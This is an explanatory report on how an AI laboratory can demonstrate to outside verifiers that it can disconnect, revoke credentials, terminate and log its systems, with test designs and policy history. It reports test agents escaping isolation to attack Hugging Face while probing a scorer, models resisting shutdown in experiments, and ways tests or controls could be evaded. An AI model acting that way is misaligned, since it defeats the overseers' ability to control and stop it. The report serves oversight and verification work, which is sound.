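# How an AI laboratory can prove that it is able to shut its systems down without disclosing code or weights

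## What shutting down an AI system involves, and who wants it proved

AI laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop the most capable artificial intelligence systems and run them in large data centres, some owned and some rented. To shut such a system down, a laboratory has to cut its connections, cancel its access to other services, end its programs and keep the records of what it did. Since the summer of 2026, American legislators and agencies have been asking laboratories to be able to do this on demand, and some of those asking want proof. The proof would go to a verifier, an outside party that observes a test and judges the claim. The verifier could be a regulator, a licensed auditor or another state.

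A verifier with a full copy of the laboratory's software could answer many questions directly, but laboratories will not agree to provide one, for reasons a regulator may well share. Source code is a trade secret and could help intruders find weaknesses. Weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a model, are more sensitive because anyone with a copy and suitable machines can run the model. Giving them to an inspector would also create another copy that any future shutdown would have to reach. The verifier therefore has to judge from outside, and the evidence it should examine depends on what there is to shut down.

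### Where a frontier model runs

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. It is stored as a set of very large files. To run it, a laboratory copies the files into the memory of specialised processors. Using a loaded copy to compute an answer is called inference. A laboratory with many customers runs many copies at once, in different buildings. The copies are interchangeable, so losing one of them, or fifty, only makes users wait longer. So, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* observes, a company can turn off individual servers but has no single plug to pull.

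These copies are placed automatically by an orchestrator, which is software that starts, places and restarts jobs across many machines. When a server fails, the orchestrator detects the missing copy and starts another one elsewhere. This can work against a shutdown, because switching off a server on purpose produces much the same signals as a failure.

A model on its own only produces output. It becomes an agent when someone connects it to software that lets it take actions, such as running code or using accounts. In *The Law of Stop*, the law professor Oren Perez (2026) illustrates the difference with an email. A model asked to send one only produces a request, and the program that holds the email account has to send it. That program is conventional software, so conventional measures will stop it whatever the model produces. One such measure is revoking its credentials, the passwords, keys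 and tokens that give a program access to a service. The services that accept these credentials are called relying services, and many of them belong to other companies.

An AI laboratory runs its systems for training and testing as well as for customers. A training run uses a great many processors for weeks or months and periodically saves a checkpoint, a complete copy of the current weights, so that it can resume after a fault. Agents also work inside training runs and tests, sometimes with fewer restrictions than the public version has. Some of the machines belong to a cloud company, which physically controls their power and decides what the laboratory can see of the building.

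Control is also divided when a business runs its own agents on a model that it reaches over the internet. Goryachev (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes*, points out that the business can revoke its agent's credentials and take the agent offline in its own environment, but can do nothing beyond that. The laboratory can refuse to serve the agent, but it cannot cancel a password that the business issued. If a laboratory has published a model's weights for anyone to download, it cannot shut down the copies.

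"We can shut it down" therefore has no definite meaning until the laboratory specifies what "it" covers. The declared system is the list of sites, machines, models, agents and credentials that the laboratory says the shutdown covers. A verifier can test a claim about a declared system, but checking that the list is complete is a separate and harder problem.

The running example in this report is a laboratory with 20,000 servers at three sites, one of them rented. Each server draws 10 kilowatts, so the fleet draws 200 megawatts when busy. The servers run 1,000 agents, as well as the model copies that serve customers and any models in training. Each agent gets into other services with access tokens, which are temporary credentials that expire 60 minutes after they are issued. The figures are invented, but the layout is ordinary.

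### Four actions, none of which implies another

A shutdown capability is the ability to do four things to a declared system within a stated time:

1. disconnect it, which means cutting every network path between the system and anything outside it;
2. revoke its credentials, so that every relying service refuses them;
3. terminate its processes, meaning the running programs, training jobs included, and keep the orchestrator from starting them again;
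4. preserve its logs, the records of what the system did, in a form that neither the system nor the staff can quietly alter.

None of these guarantees the others. Suppose one of the thousand agents does purchasing for a customer. At noon it holds a token issued ten minutes earlier, and it has left an order with a supplier for release at one o'clock. The laboratory then decides to stop it.

If the engineers only cut the network, the agent keeps computing. The model still produces a next step, the program still tries to carry it out, and the work resumes as soon as someone restores the connection. The supplier still ships the goods, because the order went out before the cut.

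Suppose instead that they only end the agent's process. The computing stops, but the token stays valid until 12:50, and any other program with a copy can use it. The order still goes out at one. The orchestrator may also soon start a replacement on another server, unless someone has told it that the process was ended on purpose.

Revoking only the token makes the supplier refuse the agent's next request, but the agent keeps computing and keeps any access that needs no token, which may include access to other agents on the same network.

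Suppose the engineers do all three, but the routine that clears a server for its next job erases the agent's records. The agent has stopped, but nobody can now find out whether it had started a second agent under another account, so nobody can tell whether the shutdown was complete. Keeping perfect records would not by itself stop an agent, however.

None of the four actions cancels the order with the supplier. Only the supplier can do that, and the laboratory would need the logs to find out whom to call. Perez illustrates the general point with a chemical plant, which operators have to shut down in a set sequence because cutting the power without regard to the state of the reaction can cause the very release they wanted to prevent. A halted AI system likewise leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent, and someone has to close each of them in turn. The sequence of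 the four actions also matters, because ending processes first may destroy evidence that existed only in memory, and cutting the network first may block the engineers' own revocation commands.

### Capability, authority and willingness

The phrase "kill switch" is also ambiguous. People use it to mean the technical capability to stop a system, the authority to order its use, and, without quite noticing, the willingness to go through with it. Perez argues that stopping is a legal and institutional practice, and that the device is only one part of it. He divides the practice into four questions: what can be interrupted, who may interrupt it, what evidence justifies doing so, and whose knowledge counts in the decision.

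Perez recounts that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend access by any foreign national to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It was therefore able to cut off access, though not selectively, and the dispute was over authority and evidence. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a statutory process for it, and argued that the weakness the government had cited was narrow and already known. Access returned in stages and was complete on 1 July.

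A system can also fail in the opposite way, by stopping for someone who has no right to stop it. In one case that Perez cites, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. That agent would have passed a test that checks only whether a system shuts down when told to.

Perez's best example of a failure of willingness is from February 2026, when a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, and he died ten days later. The button worked, and anyone present had the right to press it. Trained people with clear instructions do not always do better. Perez cites a finding that only about 3 per cent of unstable aircraft approaches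 end in the go-around that the rules require.

OpenAI has tried to deal with hesitation by making a pause the default. According to Axios, an automated monitor now alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous, and the responders must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. The company's stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Goryachev, a consultant, cautions that the 30 minutes are the time allowed for checking an alert, and that OpenAI has not stated how long it takes to stop an agent after the first alert.

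A demonstration, in which a laboratory shuts down a system in front of a verifier to support its claim, bears most directly on capability. A verifier can establish authority by reading statutes, contracts and the laboratory's internal rules. Willingness is much harder to establish, because a shutdown at an agreed time shows little about whether the laboratory would carry out an unplanned one that disrupted its largest customers.

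Perez studied how often stops happen in practice, using about 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. Two language models from different laboratories coded the incidents independently under a protocol fixed in advance. No stop occurred in roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents he retained, but that figure includes cases where a stop was possible. In those cases, legal authority was mostly what was missing for deepfakes, fraud, biased risk scores and other informational, economic or societal harms. Someone could have intervened, but nobody clearly had the right to. For physical harms and for agents, the technical capacity to stop the system was mostly what was missing.

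The 80 per cent figure probably overstates how rarely people step in, because a database of reported harms will tend to miss systems that somebody halted in time. Much of the sample also has little to do with a frontier laboratory's servers. Stops became more likely as the autonomy of the system rose. This is compatible with the finding about missing capacity, which concerns only incidents where a stop was possible and did not come, while the trend in stops concerns all incidents. The split between the two kinds of gap is the more useful result here. If it holds, new legal powers alone would do least for agents, because a company that lacks the means to stop a system cannot obey an order to stop it.

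### The incident of July 2026 and the demands that followed

In July 2026 OpenAI was internally testing its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, with reduced safeguards. According to Perez's summary of the later investigations, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and reached the open internet, where some 700 of them took part in compromising the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* reports that OpenAI made the matter public on 21 July, about a week after Hugging Face had reported the breach, and named its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a more capable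 unreleased one. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's automated scorer worked. OpenAI has since claimed, Axios reports, that its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Hugging Face could block the intrusion into its own systems but could not end the agents' processes on OpenAI's machines. OpenAI could have ended them, but for those four days it did not know that its agents were responsible.

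Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) introduced H.R. 9917, the U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) presented it as a response to threats of this kind. The incident was the occasion for the bill but is very unlikely to have been its origin, because the text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the incident.

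Under that text the Secretary of Homeland Security would make rules for companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue from an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop. These companies would have to maintain the technical ability to stop inference, terminate users' access, suspend access for particular accounts, users or patterns of use, and "shut down such technology". If the Secretary determined that a "covered incident" had occurred, the department could order any of these actions. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (its operating data), notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it had obeyed. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

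The draft does not fully address the four actions. It leaves "shut down" undefined. It requires companies to be able to lock users out of the model, but does not cover the credentials that the model's agents hold for other people's services. The duty to preserve records begins only with an order. The department would have to verify compliance by "audit, telemetry, on-site inspection, or other forensic review" after a company had confirmed it, but nothing in the draft obliges a laboratory to show beforehand that its switch works. The draft also covers only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", so it may not cover that month's attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents were in a structured test when they got out. Hugging Face was no part of the test, but whether that puts the attack outside it could be argued either way, and the draft does not settle the matter.

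The official record of the U.S. Congress shows that the bill was introduced on 23 July. According to Goryachev, it was with the House Committee on Homeland Security on 4 September, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required the largest developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". The bill defined this as ceasing to train the covered model and ceasing to operate it and its derivatives, wherever the developer controlled them. This definition improves on most later ones by covering training as well as use. It also excludes copies in other hands, which a developer cannot stop. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. A year later he signed SB 53, a compromise that CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes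 as a requirement for transparency rather than regulatory control. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, but not to be able to shut down their models.

On 18 September 2026 Newsom returned to the idea in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which directed two state agencies to report by 16 November on the technical feasibility and likely efficacy of several changes to state law. One change would station auditors inside the laboratories. Another would require a "kill switch" for frontier models, its efficacy "verified on an ongoing basis by an independent verification organization". The order does not define the switch, but it is more precise about verification, which would have to be ongoing, so a single successful test would not be enough. The order itself places no duty on any laboratory.

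The agencies responded with a report titled "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond", dated 16 November, which Newsom presented two days later. According to CalMatters, it recommends that developers of large AI systems "demonstrate the ability to shut down models in emergencies". Random Lengths News describes the same proposal as a requirement to develop "verified risk-containment protocols". These requirements differ because an auditor can verify a protocol by reading it, whereas a demonstration requires actually shutting something down. Which one a laboratory would face depends on how the legislature words the statute.

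The report also proposes letting state officials order a halt themselves. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, they would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat, or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect at once, pending court review, and officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. None of this is law, and California's legislators could not propose bills to enact it before 7 December, when they were due back. The state does not yet have the independent verification organisations it means to rely on, because the criteria for certifying them are not due until 1 May 2027. Their independence is already a concern. CalMatters quotes a staff member of METR, which itself evaluates models for laboratories, telling a state senate hearing that auditors feel "soft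 pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies they audit. The report therefore suggests that the state might assign auditors instead of letting companies hire them.

The fullest official description of a shutdown is a set of ten "key practices" published on 16 October by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. They address incidents that arise while companies train and test highly capable agents. According to a summary in the National Law Review, the practices cover all four actions. Operators should build mechanisms to block, contain or terminate agents rapidly, shut down the affected runs automatically and pause similar agents, revoke any credentials the agents accessed, and keep time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs that would let an investigator reconstruct what happened. They should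 also check that the shutdown mechanisms work before restarting anything. The Vanguard USA adds that the agencies want shutdown policies to cover monitor outages and tampering as well as misbehaviour, so that operators also stop agents they can no longer monitor. The practices are voluntary and leave the checking mainly to operators, though they recommend working with outside auditors.

At the start of December 2026, the American texts on shutdown were a vetoed bill, a pending bill, an order to write recommendations, the recommendations, and voluntary guidance. Europe has given a regulator more authority. Since 2 August, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to request measures from providers of general-purpose models, including restricting a model or withdrawing it from the EU market, as Goryachev notes. The office can therefore have a model taken off sale, but this power comes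 with no duty to demonstrate anything in advance. Perez examined forty instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stopping requirements in seven. None gives a complete account of how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when operation may resume.

### Four causes of failure

Suppose the example laboratory orders a full shutdown at noon, and at ten past twelve the meters at the rented site show 40 servers still drawing their 10 kilowatts each. That is 400 kilowatts out of 200 megawatts, or 0.2 per cent. There are four quite different possible explanations for this reading.

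Some machines may keep running after a laboratory sends the stop command. This may be a mistake, for example if someone left two rows of machines off the list when the laboratory extended its lease, so the command never went to them. It may be neglect, for example if the engineers knew that the command had stopped reaching a rented site after an upgrade, but nobody found the time to repair it for eight months. The laboratory may also be cheating, by keeping the machines at work on purpose and telling the verifier that they are storage. Or the model itself may have acted to keep them running.

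Regulators have long experience with cheating. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to deceive emissions tests, and Perez notes that the company's managers and engineers were responsible for the scheme, not the cars. Regulators can be less sure that an AI system would play no part in a deception, because some frontier models have acted to avoid shutdown in controlled experiments. The scenarios were artificial, however, and don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

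Each cause needs a different remedy. A better inventory deals with mistakes, and frequent practice exposes neglect. Neither does much against a dishonest laboratory, so in that case the verifier needs measurements that the laboratory does not control. A model that resists shutdown requires controls that it cannot reach, and an honest laboratory then has every reason to help the verifier find the 40 servers. The causes can also combine, since a resisting model or a cheating manager could use a gap that an engineer left by accident.

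## Showing that a system has been disconnected

A system is disconnected when it has lost every path by which it could send or receive data. In the example laboratory, agents reach customers and the services that rely on them over the internet, but the three sites also exchange data over private lines, the servers within each site exchange data with one another, and engineers use a separate network to repair machines that no longer respond. The rented site also has any connections the cloud company installed for its own purposes. Another path links an agent to its model, because the program that carries out the agent's actions often runs on a different server from the model that chooses them. Cutting this link leaves the program without instructions and the model unable to act.

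The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on computer security, issued interim advice on agents after several incidents in which AI systems did things nobody had authorised. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* dates the advice to 20 August 2026. According to Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the NCSC wants organisations always to be able to "pull the plug" on their agents at once. It warns that stopping the agent's own process may not be enough, and recommends controls that quickly restrict network access and interrupt communication between agents and the infrastructure that runs their models. The advice is for organisations that build environments for highly autonomous agents. It is not binding, and formal guidance will eventually replace it.

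The NCSC also wants operators to restrict agents well before any emergency. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said in a statement on the summer's incidents that relying on detection after the event would not be enough. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) sets out the four levels of network access in the August advice. At level 1 an agent can reach the whole internet, at level 2 only an approved list of destinations, and at level 3 only the service that runs its model. At level 4 it can reach nothing outside its own sealed environment, where the model also runs.

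These levels also affect how much a verifier has to check. An agent at level 3 has one permitted channel, whereas nobody could list all the destinations open to an agent at level 1. However, many useful agents cannot go beyond level 2, including the purchasing agent in the earlier example, which has to reach suppliers.

### Ways of cutting a path

Engineers usually disconnect a system through software. They can block its traffic by adding a rule to a firewall, which checks each packet of data against its rules and discards any that they forbid. They can also withdraw the system's routes. Routers, the machines that pass traffic between networks, keep tables of where to forward each packet, and they cannot forward packets to a destination that has no entry. To separate the system physically, engineers unplug the cable or open a switch in the line.

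A one-way link carries data in only one direction, typically over an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. Military and intelligence networks use such links to move data between levels of secrecy. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* notes that the NCSC issued new guidance earlier in 2026 on systems that control these transfers. A system with a one-way link can still either send or receive data, so it counts as disconnected only if both sides have agreed to exempt that link.

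| Method | What an outsider can observe | An error that undoes it |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall rule | Test connections fail. The rules themselves stay out of sight unless the laboratory shows them. | An older rule, higher in the list, still lets a maintenance tool through. |
| Route withdrawal | The laboratory's addresses disappear from public routing tables, which anyone can consult. Private routes stay out of sight. | An engineer once entered a backup route by hand and forgot it. |
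| Physical separation | An inspector can see the gap, and a meter on the line reads zero. | One machine has a second cable to another network. |
| One-way link | An inspector can see that one end has no transmitter. | Someone has added an ordinary cable beside it to make repairs easier. |

Another weakness of withdrawing a public route is that it blocks only traffic coming in from the internet. Packets can still leave the building if the laboratory's routers keep forwarding them. Most programs would stop working because they wait for replies, but a program that needs no reply could keep sending data.

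All of this concerns traffic that leaves a site. Cutting the lines at the boundary doesn't stop traffic between machines inside, and an outsider watching the boundary can't see that traffic. Communication among agents made the July incident so large. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* concludes that testing agents one at a time can miss what they can do together, and proposes a "stand-down drill" with the agents working as a team. Internal traffic is much harder to cut than traffic at the boundary. A site may have a dozen lines to the outside, but it has thousands of connections between servers, and two agents can also exchange messages through shared storage.

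### The numbered-message test

To test disconnection, the verifier needs programs inside the system whose messages would reach it if a path were open. Suppose it picks 1,000 of the laboratory's 20,000 servers at random, and the laboratory starts a small test agent on each, with the same network permissions as the working agents. From eleven o'clock, each test agent sends one message a second, over every permitted channel, to a server that the verifier owns. Each message carries a digital signature, which only the holder of that agent's secret key can produce but anyone can check. Each also carries a number, one higher than the last, so a gap in the numbers shows that a message went missing. Some of the messages should need no reply, so that they still arrive if traffic can leave the system but not enter it.

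At noon, when each agent has sent message 3,600 and the verifier knows what normal traffic looks like, the verifier gives the order to disconnect. If the last message to arrive on a channel is number 3,642, the laboratory took 42 seconds to close that channel, give or take a second. Message numbers are more reliable than arrival times alone, because a message can be delayed in a queue. An email that arrives at 12:04 may have been sent before the channel was cut, and its number shows whether it was. The disconnection time for the whole system is that of its slowest channel, so if 999 agents stop sending within a minute and one is still sending at 12:10, the laboratory has not disconnected the system.

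Incoming traffic needs a separate test. The verifier's server sends numbered messages to the test agents, which store whatever reaches them. The verifier later collects the stored messages to see where the numbers stop.

However, the verifier's server would also stop receiving messages if the laboratory ended the test agents' processes and left the network as it was. The difference matters because the network cut is needed most when a process will not end. The test therefore needs a positive control, a check that the method would have detected activity had there been any. The laboratory has to leave the test agents running while they are disconnected and reconnect them afterwards. If it reconnects them ten minutes after the last message, the next number to arrive should be about 4,242, because the agents kept counting. An agent that had stopped and restarted would begin again at 1, or at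 3,643 if it had saved its count.

A dishonest laboratory could defeat this control with a program that works out the right number from the clock. The verifier can prevent that by placing a second receiver inside the site, on the machine's side of the cut. The inner receiver should keep getting messages while the outer one gets none. If the order also covers internal traffic, neither receiver will get messages, and an inspector has to read the count from a screen attached to the machine.

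With more test agents, the verifier is more likely to find a small gap. If 40 of the 20,000 servers stay connected by mistake, the chance that a random sample of n servers includes at least one of them is roughly 1 − (1 − n/20,000)^40. With 100 test agents the chance is 18 per cent, with 1,000 it is 87 per cent, and with 1,500 it is about 96 per cent. The verifier will not find the 40 servers by sampling if they are missing from the declared list.

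A laboratory's own control screen cannot replace this test. Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, calls a green dashboard indicator insufficient evidence. He proposes a drill in which an employee withdraws a test agent's permission while it has a supplier notification pending and an account update queued, and someone independent checks what happened to both. An opinion article in Gulf News adds that a dashboard can show no activity while connected services are still processing earlier instructions. In a disconnection test, a queued instruction that goes out after the disconnection does not mean that a path stayed open, so the verifier should record it separately.

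### Paths that nobody has listed

The numbered messages travel only over channels that both sides know about. If the laboratory has forgotten or concealed a line at the rented site, that line can stay open even though every test agent's messages stop on schedule. This is the main weakness of any such test, and adding more test agents will not fix it.

Organisations that have nothing to hide face the same problem. In a discussion of automated cyber defence, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, listed some questions that still need research, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. One is whether AI could analyse traffic logs and show conclusively that an organisation knows every route by which clients connect to it. Another is whether AI could examine a program and establish every network call it could ever make. The second analysis would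 be of limited use to a verifier, because it requires access to the program, which the laboratory wants to keep secret, and because an agent that can write and run new code is not limited to the calls in its original program.

Until someone answers those questions, a verifier has three ways of looking for unknown paths. The most direct is to put its own traffic meter on every line that leaves a site. A meter can count the data passing in each direction without reading them, whichever program sent them. Large transfers are easy to see, since copying a terabyte of weights would fill a line of 10 gigabits a second for about 13 minutes. A short instruction to an outside service might be only a few hundred bytes, which almost any background traffic would hide, so the meter should read exactly zero after a full disconnection.

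The verifier can also use the meters to look for unmetered connections. Before the order, the test agents send 100 gigabytes to the verifier's server, and the verifier adds up what the meters counted. If the total is only 80 gigabytes, the other 20 left through an unmetered connection. This test finds only connections that the test traffic uses, so it would miss a radio link that was idle at the time.

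Meters also reveal business information. Hourly traffic gives a fair idea of how many customers a laboratory has and whether a new product is selling, and a burst between two sites may indicate that a training run has reached a milestone. The laboratory can reasonably ask that the meters report nothing before the order and only whether the count was zero afterwards. At the rented site, the boundary may also carry traffic from the cloud company's other customers, who have not agreed to be metered, so the verifier would have to place its meters around the laboratory's own rows.

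Decoys reveal much less, and nothing about customers or volumes. The verifier sets up servers that nobody has a legitimate reason to contact, some on the internet and some inside the site, and treats any contact after the order as evidence of an open path. A decoy can catch a path that no one has listed if something tries to use it, but an untouched decoy is weak evidence because nothing may have tried. A simple program on each sampled server can improve the odds by trying to reach the decoys in every ordinary way. The verifier also has to know whose traffic it has caught, which Hugging Face could not tell in July. The NCSC encourages operators to make their agents' activity easy for third parties to attribute, and Turner mentions two emerging ways to do this: network addresses that outsiders can look up and identifying information in outgoing messages.

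Inspectors on site can trace each cable from the building's entry point, compare what they find with the drawings and search for radio equipment. They may find an idle line, which neither a meter on another line nor a decoy would detect. But inspection discloses more about the laboratory than the other methods do, including how many machines it has, who made them and how much room there is for more. Inspectors also cannot tell what passes through a cable by looking at it, and their findings go out of date as soon as someone plugs in another one, unless the inspectors have sealed the unused sockets.

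Together, the methods cover some of each other's gaps. Inspection establishes how many lines there are, meters then monitor those lines, and decoys give some chance of catching what the inspectors missed. How much of this a verifier needs depends on how far it trusts the laboratory. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty mechanisms for governing AI models in use and finds that fifteen rest on technology already in commercial production. That readiness holds only when the company running the model cooperates and the users have low to medium capability. The paper rates none of the mechanisms adequate against a company with the resources of a state. The same distinction between cooperative and uncooperative companies applies to disconnection tests, which the paper does not assess. With an honest laboratory, the numbered messages and a check of the firewall rules will find most mistakes.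 A verifier that has to allow for cheating also needs the meters and the inspectors.

These methods cover only the declared sites, so they would all miss undeclared copies elsewhere. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* makes the related point that containment may fail in a real emergency if an AI system has gained control of significant resources before anyone detects the risk.

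### Cutting the network without losing control

Suppose the engineers withdraw every route to the rented site at noon, and ten minutes later the power meters show that 40 servers there are still working. The engineers can't send another stop command or collect the logs, because both would have to travel over the routes they have just withdrawn. They can telephone the cloud company and ask its staff to switch the machines off, or drive there.

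The usual remedy is a separate management network. It connects to a small controller on each server's circuit board, which can switch the machine off even when the main software does not respond. The network has to run on separate equipment, or the emergency cut will disable it too. But it is also a path into and out of the system, so if the laboratory keeps it open, the verifier should record the disconnection as partial. Both sides can agree to this exception if the network carries only a few kinds of command, has its own meter, and gives the test agents no way to reach the verifier's server. The last condition is worth testing because the NCSC warns that agents might find and exploit weaknesses in the controls around them. It recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks of the configuration.

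The laboratory could instead cut the paths in stages. It would close the internet and private lines first, then use the management network to end the processes and copy the logs before closing that too. Full disconnection would take longer, because the management network would stay open until the end. The laboratory could also set servers to stop themselves whenever they lose contact with the management network. They would then stop without needing to receive a command, but an ordinary network fault could take the whole service down.

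Nvidia, which makes most of the processors that AI laboratories use, offers a product called Sentry that controls AI agents from separate hardware. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* gives its launch date as 28 September 2026. Sentry runs on BlueField-4, a network card with its own processor, so it does not depend on the server's main software. Nvidia (2026) describes a design in which agents run on one set of processors and the card sits on their only path to the model, where it inspects the traffic between them and enforces rules about what the agents may reach. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) reports that Sentry can quarantine and stop an agent that tries to cross its software boundary. Nvidia claims that containment takes milliseconds.

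That figure is a vendor's claim, and a verifier should treat it as unverified until somebody independent has measured it. It also covers only enforcement, not the time needed to recognise that something is wrong. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* considers it an open question whether Sentry can reliably detect and prevent every unwanted action, and points out that Nvidia supplies both the hardware that runs the agents and the hardware that watches them.

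If Sentry works as described, it would cut the link between agent and model that concerns the NCSC. It might also help control traffic inside a site. WWT, an Nvidia partner, writes that in one Nvidia design all Ethernet traffic between racks passes through a BlueField-4 card. This does not include traffic within a rack, and a laboratory with older machines would need new hardware. The "only path" claim also depends on how a particular building is wired, so a verifier would need to inspect the links before relying on it.

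Sentry is meant to be out of the agent's reach, which would help an honest laboratory whose model resists a shutdown. It would do much less to expose a dishonest laboratory, because the operator sets the rules that the card enforces and could write one that lets 40 servers stay connected.

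## Showing that its credentials have been revoked

Disconnecting the three sites does not disable credentials that can be used from elsewhere. If an agent has passed its token to a program on another company's server, that program can still place orders with the supplier even when the meters at all three sites read zero. The laboratory therefore has to make sure the credentials no longer work from anywhere, and the evidence that it has done so is found at the services that accept them.

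A credential is revoked once every relying service that used to accept it refuses it. People often use the word more loosely. They may call a credential revoked when the laboratory has deleted it at the issuer, the server that hands out credentials and records which are valid, even though services that never consult the issuer still accept it. They may also use the word for a credential that has expired, which the services would have refused without an order to revoke it.

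An agent can keep working in an open session after a service has begun refusing its credential for new logins, because services usually check a credential at login and then let the session run. WorkOS's *How to implement OIDC back-channel logout, and why almost nobody has* notes that if a company disables the account an hour after login, the application is not notified. A standard for closing such sessions from outside has been final since 2022, but WorkOS, which sells login software, claims that hardly anyone has implemented it.

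### What an agent holds

An agent typically gets into an online service with an access token under OAuth, a widely used standard for giving a program limited access to an account. It often also holds a renewal token (a "refresh token" in the standard), which it can exchange for a new access token when the old one expires. If the laboratory cancels only the access tokens, any agent with a renewal token can get a new access token within seconds. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), the internet standard on the subject, requires issuers to support revoking renewal tokens but only recommends it for access tokens.

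Servers and programs often identify themselves to one another with certificates, which are signed statements that a key belongs to a particular machine or program. Many outside companies instead give customers a fixed key, a long string of characters that works until somebody cancels it. An agent can also delegate part of its authority to a second agent, which then holds its own credential.

| Credential | Who can cancel it | What may still work afterwards |
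|---|---|---|
| Access token | The issuer | The token itself, at services that do not consult the issuer |
| Renewal token | The issuer | Access tokens that the agent has already obtained with it |
| Certificate | The authority that signed it | The certificate, at services with an out-of-date list |
| Fixed key | The company that issued it, sometimes at the press of a button in the laboratory's account there | Other keys to the same account |
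| Delegated credential | Its issuer, on the instruction of whoever delegated it | Authority that the second agent holds from someone else |

Suppose the purchasing agent has delegated price comparison to a second agent, which also compares prices for a customer under that customer's authority. *VERA* (2026), a proposal for revoking delegations between agents in different organisations, requires a system to withdraw one delegation without disturbing an agent that has another valid source of authority. An agent must stop once it has lost all its sources of authority, even if those sources were in several companies. This makes sense in ordinary business, because the customer did nothing wrong. In a full shutdown, however, the laboratory's own revocation is not enough, and the customer must also withdraw its authority.

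### Why revocation takes time

Lodderstedt and colleagues describe two designs for access tokens. In one, the token only refers to a record that the issuer keeps, so the service has to check with the issuer whenever an agent presents it. In the other, a self-contained token carries everything the service needs, usually with the issuer's digital signature, so the service does not contact the issuer. Cancelling a self-contained token at the issuer therefore does not affect the service. If the service checks only the signature and contents, it will accept the token until it expires, even after the issuer disables the account behind it, as the blog API Evangelist (2026) points out.

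If a laboratory orders revocation at 12:00, a self-contained token issued at 11:55 with a 60-minute life still works until 12:55. The agent, or anyone with a copy of the token, therefore has access for 55 minutes after the order. If the laboratory's 1,000 agents obtained such tokens at times spread evenly over the hour before the order, about 500 tokens still work at 12:30, and the last expires just before 1:00.

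Now suppose the services check each token's status with the issuer but store the answer for five minutes to save time. A service that checked just before noon will accept the token until just before 12:05. The revocation also takes time to reach the server that answers the checks. If that takes 20 seconds, a service that checks at 12:00:19 still gets the old answer and relies on it until 12:05:19. Access therefore lasts at most five minutes plus the delivery time.

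Checking for revocation on every use would remove the five-minute delay but add a network exchange to each request. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes the extra exchange as acceptable in most cases. It also discusses issuing tokens that last only about five minutes and making agents keep renewing them, but the renewals also slow transactions down.

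Issuers can also announce a revocation instead of waiting for services to check. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines standard messages for this, including one for a revoked session and another for changes to a credential, such as the revocation of a certificate. The receiving service can then cut off access at once, but it has to act on the message. An older method, for certificates only, is for the signing authority to publish a revocation list in the format defined by the internet standard RFC 5280. A service that downloads the list once a day may accept a revoked certificate for most of a day. The Online Certificate Status Protocol lets a service check a single certificate, but services may store those results too, so they can also be out of date.

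If each of the 1,000 agents makes one request a second, they can make 300,000 requests in five minutes. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) proposes limiting how many times a credential can be used as well as how long it lasts. In a simulation in which an agent made 100 calls per time step, a credential that lasted 60 steps allowed 6,000 unauthorised calls after revocation. Announcing the revocation allowed 500 calls, because the announcement took five steps to arrive. A credential that the agent had to renew after every 50 uses allowed 50 calls, and would have allowed no more if the agent had been faster.

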